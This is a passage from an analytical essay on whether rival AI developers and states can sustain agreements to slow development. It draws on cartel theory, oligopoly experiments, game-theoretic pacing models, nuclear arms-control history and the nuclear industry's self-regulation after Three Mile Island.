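A round here is the time the other firms need to notice cheating and respond. If firms discount the future only because of an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, the condition gives the longest time cheating can go unnoticed without the agreement collapsing.

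| Number of firms | Smallest discount factor | Longest delay before punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 7.3 years |
| 3 | 0.67 | 4.3 years |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3.0 years |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.1 years |

Firms also discount the future when the game might end, so these delays may be too generous. If there is a 30 per cent chance in each round that someone wins outright before the next, the discount factor is 0.70 even without interest, which is enough for three rivals but not for four. At 40 per cent, only two rivals can keep an agreement.

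Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but not certain. Charging the lowest price is still an equilibrium if every firm expects the others to do the same. The condition also assumes that a cheat can serve the whole market, which a company short of computing power can't do. Fonseca and Normann note that in some models of price competition, the required discount factor falls as firms join.

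### Staying outside

A firm that dislikes the terms of a cartel can also refuse to join. Selten's purely theoretical paper, *A simple model of imperfect competition* (1973), isolates this problem by assuming that members cannot break their agreed quotas. Each firm decides whether to take part in the bargaining, the participants agree on output quotas, and then all firms choose how much to produce. An outsider benefits when the members cut their output, because the price rises for everybody.

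Suppose a monopolist in this market would earn 100. If all *n* firms join, each earns 100/*n*. If one stays out and at least two others make the best deal they can, the outsider earns 25 in Selten's model, however many members there are. With three firms, joining is better (33 against 25). With four, both choices earn the same, and with five or more, staying out is better. Selten concluded that five is the dividing line between few competitors and many.

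### Rivals in the laboratory

Experimenters have since had people play the role of these firms and choose how much to produce. In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) reviewed earlier experiments of this kind and ran new ones with two to five firms. They found some collusion with two firms, while three tended to produce at the Nash equilibrium level. Markets with four or five firms were never collusive and often produced more than the equilibrium amount.

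Extra time may not be enough for larger groups to learn lasting collusion. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth had participants play for 1,200 rounds, pairs gradually learned to collude, as in an earlier study of the same length, but no group of four became permanently collusive. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combines the results of earlier studies with two new experiments involving 368 participants. Tacit collusion, meaning cooperation without explicit agreement, fell from two firms to three and again from three to four.

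The number of firms may not itself determine whether they collude. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021) pointed out in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* that adding a firm in the usual design also changes what each firm gains by colluding and by cheating. They ran 20-round markets with 360 participants. In the usual design, average output was 2 per cent above the Nash level with two firms and 30 per cent above it with four. When they adjusted the payoffs so that the gains from colluding and from cheating were the same in every market, average output was within 2 per cent of the Nash level with two, three and four firms. Small markets still varied more, and individual firms held their output down in 5.8 of the 20 rounds with two firms and in 3.0 with four. But most of the effect of the number of firms on average output had disappeared, so an extra firm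 matters mainly because it changes the incentives.

Communication changes the results far more. Fonseca and Normann had 168 students play the price game in markets of two, four, six or eight. Each player named a price from 0 to 100, and the one with the lowest price sold to 300 simulated customers. A game lasted at least 20 rounds, and after that each further round had a five-in-six chance of being played. The players could not communicate in one phase, but in another they could exchange typed messages for a minute before each round, though nothing they agreed was binding.

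| Firms in the market | Average selling price without chat | With chat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

In markets of four firms, a minute of chat raised the price by 75 points, while cutting the number of firms to two without any chat raised it by only 44. Eight firms that could talk did slightly better than two that could not, although the condition rules out cooperation among more than six firms when the discount factor is five-sixths. The agreements among eight were unstable, and their prices fell as the game went on. Groups of four that chatted in the first phase kept their average price at 67 even after the experimenters switched the chat off.

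Several studies of prosecuted cartels, however, found no simple link between the number of firms and the likelihood of collusion. Fonseca and Normann suggest this is because court records cover only cartels that chose to talk and got caught. Two firms may earn enough without talking, so they have less reason to risk getting caught.

### From prices to safety

An agreement about safety differs from one about prices in several ways, some of which make it easier to keep. When a cartel gains a member, everyone's share of the profit shrinks, which is why the condition becomes stricter as *n* grows. The benefit of avoiding a catastrophe, as in Polborn's model, doesn't shrink this way, so the number of parties may matter less for safety than for prices, though developers would still be dividing a market.

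Cheating may also harm the cheat. If the risk from one round of cutting corners has an expected cost to the cheat of a fifth of what it gains, the required discount factor falls from 0.75 to 0.69 for four rivals, but only from 0.90 to 0.875 for ten. Shared danger also makes the punishment more frightening but harder to carry out. A price war costs the cartel money but benefits customers, whereas punishing a reckless developer by racing too endangers the punishers and the public as well.

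Care is also much harder to observe than a price. A customer can show one seller another's quotation, but people outside a company have no similar document showing which tests it skipped. Stigler's arithmetic about leaks still applies to the people inside. If each person who knows of a breach has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it, a breach that needs 100 people has a 63 per cent chance of coming out, while one that needs five has a 5 per cent chance. A huge training run needs many staff and a lot of electricity, whereas a handful of managers can shorten a safety review. Limits on the size or speed of training should therefore be easier to police than promises to be careful.

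The greatest difficulty may be that the rivalry might not last. The leading companies of 2026 have repeatedly overtaken one another, which suits long-term bargaining. But if they come to believe that the next system could give its owner a permanent lead, the threat of later punishment would no longer deter them from breaking a pact, and it could fail when it is most needed.

### A safety threshold that moves

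In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh combined several of these features in one model. Two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1 and which neither firm can influence. There is no danger while the stronger firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow with the distance. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing systems stay risky until safety catches up.

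At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, while its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit when they advance together. If they pace, they move side by side at speed *g*, exactly on the threshold, and run no risk. A pacing firm with a lead waits for the other to catch up, unless safety is so far behind that it prefers to race on.

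Two comparisons determine what happens. If both firms pace instead of racing, each gives up growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's progress still hurts it. For example, let α be 40 per cent a year, let β be 30 per cent, and let safety advance at half of full speed. The two cutoffs are then 5 and 20 per cent a year. (The example assumes a constant hazard above the threshold. If the hazard rises with distance, the comparison uses the constant hazard that would make racing equally attractive.)

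If the hazard is below 5 per cent a year, the firms cannot sustain pacing. Each can secure the profits of a race by racing, whatever the other does, and it values those profits more than safety. Between 5 and 20 per cent, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Above 20 per cent, pacing is still an equilibrium, but constant racing by both firms is not, because a leader does better to slow down for a while even against a rival that never slows.

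An agreement can make a difference in the middle region. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, two level firms would each earn 0.40 from pacing and 0.345 from racing, for every unit of their current profit rate. Yet a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race earns 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. Neither firm wants to slow down first unless it expects the other to follow. A grim trigger, under which a firm that stops pacing faces a race from then on, can hold them both to pacing. The threat is believable because racing is an equilibrium.

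The cutoffs fall as safety research speeds up. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in my example, they halve, to 2.5 and 10 per cent. Money spent on safety can therefore make an agreement possible where none was before. But these comparisons count only the firms' lost profits, so with the original numbers two firms would race at a hazard of 4 per cent a year even if the disaster killed millions of people. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about such losses would find pacing easier.

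Next, the model lets the firms hide their progress. Each develops systems internally and releases them after a fixed lag, and its rival sees only the released systems. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds up a lead before its rival can respond. The rival will then race too, but the firm that cheated keeps its lead. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails with any lag, and if it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. In between, pacing can survive only up to a maximum lag. With the example's numbers and a discount rate of 20 per cent a year, that maximum is about five months at a hazard of 6 per cent and about 28 months at 10 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the research group METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased models.

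### Knowing where a rival stands, and what it is doing

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information about rivals can raise the risk. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper about rivalry between states, trace that finding to assumptions about the race. One, which Emery-Xu and colleagues also questioned, is that the team with the best score always wins. Another is that the teams know exactly what they must do to outdo one another. The teams also choose only once, so nobody can use information to punish a cheat. In a repeated contest, information lets rivals make conditional promises.

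The kind of information also matters. Armstrong's teams learn one another's position, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms need to learn whether a rival has gone faster than it promised. Public test scores mostly reveal position. Developers that can read the scores but not inspect one another may be worst off, because they know the race is close but can't tell whether anyone is holding back. An evaluator's report that a developer had kept to an agreed speed would help more and reveal less.

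### A bargain between leader and laggard

Stafford and Trager also examined rivals when one is ahead of the other. In their model, two states can invest in AI research, and each discovery brings immediate benefits. Research also causes occasional accidents that hurt both states. One discovery will bring transformative capability, but neither state knows which. The state that makes it first receives a benefit in every later period, and the other suffers a loss.

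In one pact that researchers have studied, the lagging state stops its own research. In return, each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older discoveries, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. The leader is certain to finish first, and both states suffer fewer accidents. If either breaks the pact, they go back to racing.

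In one worked example, the laggard will sign only if it is at least two discoveries behind, because at one behind it has too good a chance of overtaking. The leader will sign only if the gap is two or less, because at three it is likely to win anyway and has little reason to share. The pact therefore works only at a gap of exactly two. Other assumptions can give a wider range. If the immediate benefits of research are small enough, the range has no upper limit, because a distant laggard either drops out by itself or remains enough of an accident risk that the leader still finds it worthwhile to share. If those benefits are very large, the pact fails at every gap.

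Higher stakes can help rivals keep an agreement. When Stafford and Trager cut the loss from coming second from 4 units a period to 1, the pact in their example failed at every gap between leader and laggard, because the leader had too little to fear from a race. In some cases, paying the laggard cash is less reliable than sharing technology with it. The leader's lead grows while it pays, until the laggard can no longer threaten to catch up and the payments stop. A laggard that foresees this won't sign. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to race again.

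The pact can hold despite poor monitoring under some conditions, such as when transformative capability is probably a long way off or when accidents would be damaging. Stafford and Trager found workable pacts when the laggard could do research in secret and, separately, when the leader could hide its discoveries. They did not test the case where both could cheat undetected.

A deal between a leader and a laggard is probably wrong for the three leading companies of late 2026, which are nearly level, because none of them has reason to give up the prize. An equal slowdown of the kind Fudenberg and Koh describe suits them better. The leader-laggard deal could suit governments that are further apart, and it is more relevant to conflict between states than to competition between companies.

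### Few enough to agree, few enough to collude

Three or four developers are probably few enough to keep a pacing agreement, but small numbers alone would not be enough. In laboratory experiments, groups of four usually fail to cooperate without communication, though even eight participants can cooperate for a time if they can communicate. An agreement among three developers could also be threatened by a fourth that catches up while the others wait, much as the outsider in Selten's model profits from other firms' restraint. If the fourth developer were also careless, everyone would bear the risk.

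The conditions that help rivals limit a danger also help them raise prices, because both require them to agree on a limit, watch one another and be able to punish a breach. An evaluator that shows each company what the others are about to release also gives a cartel the information that Stigler thought it lacked. Rivals that meet to discuss safety may find it easier to cooperate on prices afterwards, as the groups of four did after their chat ended. Companies may even like a slowdown for the wrong reason, because it lets them spend less on research and charge more for existing models. The attempt by leading developers to slow down together in 2026 has already led to an antitrust suit.

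The public cannot tell from how well an agreement holds whether it prevents a disaster or overcharges customers, because firms have equally good reason to keep both kinds if the disaster would ruin them. They have much less reason to agree on precautions against misuse, where strangers bear most of the harm. Restricting what members learn about each other is a partial safeguard against collusion. If an outside evaluator told rivals only whether each company had stayed within the agreed limit, they would have most of what they need to pace development, and would learn nothing about prices, customers or release plans.

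## Nuclear weapons, from one holder to nine

Nuclear weapons have existed under two of the three structures. The United States alone held them from 1945 to 1949, and a small group of states, now nine, has held them since. They never spread widely, so the evidence on many holders consists of forecasts and theories. The history provides evidence mostly about accidents and conflict between states. It provides less about power concentration and almost none about misuse by outsiders, because as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has obtained a bomb.

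### The American monopoly

American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. In between, the United States gained surprisingly little from its monopoly. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that many officials expected the monopoly to give them power over Moscow. Secretary of State James Byrnes took a hard line until he saw that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations, then came to support a plan for sharing control of it. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before it had a bomb.

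Some people wanted the United States to use its monopoly to make it permanent. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell did too, according to a member of one of his audiences, because he feared a far worse war later. But the public was tired of war, and Soviet armies would probably have overrun much of Europe. American planners did not know where most of the targets were, and they had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. Most officials also believed they had plenty of time, and one war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

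Zaidi and Dafoe think that better intelligence about the Soviet programme, and more alarm about it, could have made a strike a realistic option. Ignorance of a rival's progress therefore helped to keep the peace, as it lowers the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. American restraint is weak evidence about how other monopolists would behave, because America's 13 bombs were not certain to destroy the Soviet programme. A developer whose AI could disable its rivals easily and secretly would be much more tempted to act.

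### A plan to share the monopoly

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official in the State Department, asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. The consultants included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the leading physicist of the wartime bomb project, and David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company and chaired the group. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It started from the premise that no country could keep a monopoly, because competent scientists everywhere knew the basic physics, the industry required was the same one that raises living standards, and other countries had an overwhelming incentive to catch up.

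They proposed giving the monopoly to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could run safer activities, such as power reactors, under licence. The consultants thought inspection alone would fail, because if countries ran their own dangerous plants and promised not to make weapons, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for. If only the Authority could run such plants, any such plant run by anyone else would be a violation. The Authority would also do advanced research because, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains in its history of the plan, a body that only policed others would not know enough to recognise new threats. It would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.

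The transition was the difficult part. The United States would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages and its bombs last, and the plan set no date for it to stop making bombs. Acheson's committee estimated that even the first disclosures might save a capable country as much as a year on a five-year bomb programme.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal in June 1946, and Baruch made it harder for the Soviet Union to accept. He added swift punishment for violators and an end to the Security Council veto on atomic matters, and he wanted a survey of Soviet uranium resources as the first step. Andrei Gromyko replied a few days later with a Soviet plan that put disarmament first. All countries would destroy their bombs within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. In December ten members of the United Nations atomic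 commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Any order of steps would have favoured one side. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only its secrecy about its research and its uranium to bargain with. Baruch was asking it to give up both secrets before the Americans decided whether to continue. Inspection raised a similar problem, since access thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, because Stalin was set on having a bomb and much of the American support was shallow.

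Stafford and Trager's bargain between a leader and a laggard helps to explain the failure. The bargain works only if the laggard doubts that it can catch up and the leader fears that it might. In 1946 these beliefs were reversed. Stalin thought that he could catch up, while many American officials were sure that he would need many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed American wartime science, had warned in 1944 that others could catch up within four years, and the Soviet test came about four years after the first American one. Soviet scientists had help from spies and from an official American primer on the bomb, of which the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies.

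### Two large arsenals

The United States responded to the end of its monopoly by developing the hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1952. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, the American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967. *Number of Nuclear Warheads* gives an estimated world peak of about 70,300 in 1986. Kristensen and Norris calculated in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (2013) that states had built about 125,000 warheads since 1945, and that the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) had built 97 per cent of them.

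Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, but the newcomers hardly affected the size of the build-up. That pattern is closer to Polborn's contest, in which two is the worst number of players, than to models in which every additional rival speeds up the rest. Warhead counts measure how hard states competed, but not how likely they were to go to war.

### Accidents and false alarms

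The Pentagon has published a list of 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming steps on the way down, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the ice near Thule, an American radar base in Greenland. The conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

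The political scientist Scott Sagan used declassified records of such events in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) to test two theories about organisations. Some researchers believe that an organisation can run a dangerous system almost without failure if it puts safety first, trains constantly and duplicates every critical part. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued instead that complicated systems whose parts act on one another quickly will sooner or later fail in ways nobody foresaw, and that extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding complexity. Sagan found more support for Perrow, even though the military's enormous budgets, strict discipline and strong reasons to be careful made nuclear weapons a favourable case for the first theory.

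On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots started down the runway in jets armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving out with his lights flashing. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida because someone had been running a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon. The bomber that crashed near Thule was part of a safeguard. It was there to watch the radar base and confirm whether a loss of contact meant a Soviet attack. An accidental nuclear explosion there could have looked like such an attack.

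In 81 years no nuclear weapon has exploded by accident and no false alarm has started a war, but the risk could still have been fairly high. If the chance of either event had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of 81 years without one would have been about 44 per cent.

The danger seems to depend more on how states keep their weapons than on how many states have them. A missile ready to launch within minutes leaves little time to discover a mistake. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that states kept between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads on high alert in January 2026, nearly all of them belonging to Russia and the United States.

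### Keeping others out

The two rivals still cooperated on some things. American, British and Soviet negotiators began discussing a ban on nuclear tests in 1958. Instruments abroad could pick up explosions in the air, but a small underground test could pass for an earthquake. By 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets would accept three. That summer the three governments settled for a treaty that banned all tests except underground ones. They agreed to ban what each could check from outside, as one would expect from Stigler's work on cartels. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb a year later.

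The United States and the Soviet Union then drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, while backing opposite sides in Vietnam. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but had to pursue disarmament. All other members had to forgo nuclear weapons and accept international inspection, and in return could expect help with civilian nuclear technology. The treaty now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

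India exposed a gap in these arrangements in 1974, when it exploded a device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters, including the Soviet Union, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Buyers can avoid one exporter's strict conditions by going to a laxer exporter, so the members all adopted the same conditions. Common rules of this kind work in Gan's model of AI laboratories.

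Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), treat both the treaty and the Suppliers Group as collusion, in which leading powers coordinated where their interests overlapped and made it harder for anyone else to follow them. They add that the Suppliers Group began largely as a way to keep commercial competition fair and only later concentrated on preventing the spread of weapons. The group kept sensitive technology from India until 2008, when India obtained a disputed exemption.

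Each superpower had reason to help stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because more nuclear states would have meant more crises that could drag it into a war and less influence over its allies. The United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea, both of which relied on its protection, to abandon weapons programmes in the 1970s. For most other countries, going without the bomb made sense as long as their neighbours also went without it.

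The holders also protected their own privileges. At the treaty's 2026 review conference, the United States, Russia and China publicly attacked one another's nuclear policies. Yet *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft agreement.

### Would more holders be safer?

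In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In 1975 there were at most seven, counting India and Israel, though Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Of today's nine holders, only Pakistan and North Korea got their weapons after 1975. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, three former Soviet republics gave up the weapons left on their territory, and South Africa dismantled its own. Kennedy was describing what would happen if diplomacy failed, so the forecast may have been wrong partly because diplomacy worked. Forecasters may also have assumed that a country able to build a bomb would want one.

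The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought such a slow spread was good news. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that governments start conventional wars because they hope to win quickly and easily, and that they often misjudge their chances. A government considering an attack on a nuclear state can see the danger without precise calculation, because even a few surviving warheads could destroy its cities. A small force is therefore enough to deter an enemy that can't be sure of destroying all of it. Waltz expected new holders to be careful for the same reason as the old ones, but he wanted the spread to be gradual so that other states would have time to adjust.

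Sagan answered Waltz in a book they published together in 1995. He argued that Waltz had assumed governments control their weapons perfectly, when military organisations with their own routines and interests look after them. Waltz's peace requires that nobody attacks a new holder before its force is ready, that the new holder builds weapons able to survive an attack, and that no weapon goes off by accident or without authority. Sagan doubted all three. Officers tend to see war as inevitable and so prefer to fight early, as some American generals did in the 1940s. They also tend to neglect survivable weapons that don't suit their service. And a poor state with a hostile neighbour has less money for safety devices and only minutes to judge a warning.

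Later events have partly supported each side. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested weapons, Pakistani troops occupied positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir, and hundreds of soldiers died. India fought to retake the positions but did not cross the line, as Waltz would have predicted. But Pakistan's army had planned the operation believing that its nuclear weapons would deter a full Indian response, which is closer to Sagan's view. Sagan's worry about early attack also looks justified. The United States and Israel have bombed Iranian nuclear facilities that were under international inspection, although Iran has never tested a weapon.

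The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito analyzed both sides of this argument formally in *Nuclear Proliferation and the Probability of Nuclear War* (1981). Another holder makes a deliberate nuclear attack less attractive, because more states could retaliate. It also adds another place where war could start by accident, so the overall risk can rise or fall.

The deterrent effect depends on a condition that the two economists also used in their work on arms races. Suppose an enemy fires *N* missiles at a state's *M* missiles, and each incoming missile destroys a fraction *f* of a missile on average. The state has *M* − *fN* left. If each of these could kill *v* people, and the enemy is unwilling to lose *C* people, deterrence holds as long as *v*(*M* − *fN*) ≥ *C*. If *v* is 100,000, *C* is 5 million and *f* is one half, the state needs 50 surviving missiles. Two rivals with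 100 missiles each deter one another, but if they have 60 each, only 30 would survive an attack, and either might be tempted to strike first. A new holder is therefore in most danger while its arsenal is small, and deep disarmament can also be risky. In these terms, Waltz thinks *C* is very low, and Sagan doubts that armies will keep *f* low.

In an invented example, ten states are all hostile to one another. In a given year, each holder has a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking each non-holder, any two holders have a 0.01 per cent chance of going to war, and each holder has a 0.05 per cent chance of starting a war by accident. The total annual risk is about 0.95 per cent with one holder, 2.85 per cent with five, and 0.95 per cent again with all ten, because no state is left undefended. If the accident risk is 0.2 per cent instead, the totals are 1.1, 3.6 and 2.45 per cent. In both cases the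 risk is highest at an intermediate number of holders, so someone who believes that universal ownership would be safe can still oppose the next new holder. The 0.1 per cent chance of attacking a non-holder is probably too high, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A lower figure would make accidents matter more and strengthen the case against any spread.

### Arms control at the end of 2026

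The nine holders had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to Kristensen and Korda. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles, about 130 more than a year earlier. Russia and the United States held around 83 per cent of the stockpiled warheads. The concentration index used earlier for the AI industry gives an effective number of about 2.8 holders, which means the stockpiles are roughly as concentrated as if three countries held equal shares. China's arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to 620 in a year but is still only about a seventh the size of Russia's stockpile.

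New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the two governments stopped exchanging official data under it. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by a disarmament advocate in Arms Control Today, blames President Trump, who turned down President Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's main limits during negotiations. The American government wants any new agreement to include China. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set out no steps towards limits. Trump said that the Chinese had asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons if they stopped building.

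A third nuclear power complicates parity. Two rivals can both be satisfied with equal arsenals, but if each of three states fears that the other two might join forces against it, no combination of arsenal sizes can satisfy all three. Equal arsenals would leave each state facing twice its own.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is under strain too. In May its review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) mainly blames the dispute over Iran. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement on how to improve the reviews. The treaty is still in force, and no state has tested its first nuclear weapon since North Korea did in 2006.

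### How far the bomb resembles AI

Making a nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Producing either takes large plants that inspectors can find and material that they can measure. A trained AI model is a file that can be copied at almost no cost, and a thief can take a copy while leaving the original in place. An outsider can also reproduce some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Advanced chips, which come from a handful of suppliers, are the closest thing in AI to fissile material. Controlling them could limit who trains the strongest models, but it would do much less to limit who runs a copy of an existing one.

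In a 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe doubt that even chip controls can preserve a lead, and point out that Chinese firms such as DeepSeek kept producing competitive models despite American export restrictions. Chinese models still trailed the leaders in late 2026, though nobody knows how much of the gap is due to the restrictions.

Governments paid for and owned the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI. In one way this makes AI easier to control, because a government can regulate a company, while no one could give orders to the United States or the Soviet Union. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the economic value of atomic energy was unclear in the 1940s, while AI is already in use worldwide. A government that restrains its AI companies gives up income as well as military advantage. The public has also seen what a nuclear weapon does to a city, but has no comparable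 picture of an AI catastrophe.

Deterrence may be the weakest part of the analogy. A state that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more warheads, so rivals have a natural place to stop. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI, and companies competing for customers have no similar stopping point. Waltz's case for spreading nuclear weapons also depends on the threat of punishment, which can deter a government from attacking but doesn't prevent accidents and is of little use against anonymous criminals. Owning a powerful model doesn't protect anyone from a disaster that begins in someone else's laboratory.

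The existing nuclear balance may still limit what an AI leader could do. James Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a state with a huge AI advantage could not reliably destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a single attack, because it could not rehearse the attack under real conditions and the defender could use decoys and move its weapons unpredictably. He worries more about misuse, in which AI helps individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to escape deterrence may attack anyway. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who would both do best economically by cooperating. In the simplest version of the game, they sabotage each other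 instead. Adding shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, can create conditions for them to cooperate against the spread of the technology.

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that conventional arms control fits AI badly. An inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's aircraft or submarines, so states can accept inspections. Military and civilian AI look almost the same and are used throughout the economy. To verify a limit, inspectors might have to see a country's algorithms, its training data and how its military uses them, and states would rather compete than reveal that much. For this reason they also reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

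They propose a cartel of leading states and companies, modelled on the Suppliers Group. Its members would make military AI recognisable, for instance with built-in digital markers, separate hardware or reasoning that an auditor can follow. They would share military technology only with those who accept the same standards. Governments could persuade companies to join by buying only from members. The American chemical industry supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because firms outside it stood to lose up to $600 million a year.

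The proposers of such a cartel acknowledge that it would collapse if a member that cheated could keep its lead secret for long, or if the lead were large enough to disarm the others. Fudenberg and Koh's firms would stop pacing under much the same conditions.

The cartel fits AI better than a treaty that counts weapons, because it requires the leading powers to do only what they already have some reason to want. But it addresses a narrower problem than the ones most people worry about. Military systems that are easy to recognise could make war between states less likely, but they would not slow a commercial race or prevent an accident with a civilian model. The cartel would also have less to withhold than its nuclear predecessor. The Suppliers Group could keep sensitive technology from India for decades, but no group of suppliers can withhold a model whose weights are already on the internet.

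## Nuclear power plants after Three Mile Island

Unlike nuclear weapons, most nuclear power plants are run by companies, and a regulator can shut the plants down. In the United States, these companies have also policed one another since 1979, which provides a long test of whether a limited group of firms can strengthen the precautions of its least safe member. The evidence is almost entirely about accidents.

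On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, though very little radiation escaped. A valve of the same kind had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake, but nobody had passed the lesson on.

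The utilities had rarely shared such lessons. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, many executives had seen a nuclear plant as just another power station and left its daily running to others. Officials interviewed for Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) remembered each utility working in isolation. After the accident they understood that a second one anywhere could ruin them all, hence the book's title. A presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards, and in December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

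### Inspectors, grades and a private room

The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, and described how it worked in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its report. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about twenty members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. The team spent two weeks on site and several more on preparation and review, then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

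At a conference every November, INPO's president gathered only the heads of the utilities in a private room and told them each site's grade. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. About 40 per cent of plants had a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. At the conference dinner INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 and did not mention the others. Chief executives sometimes offered to lend staff to a struggling plant.

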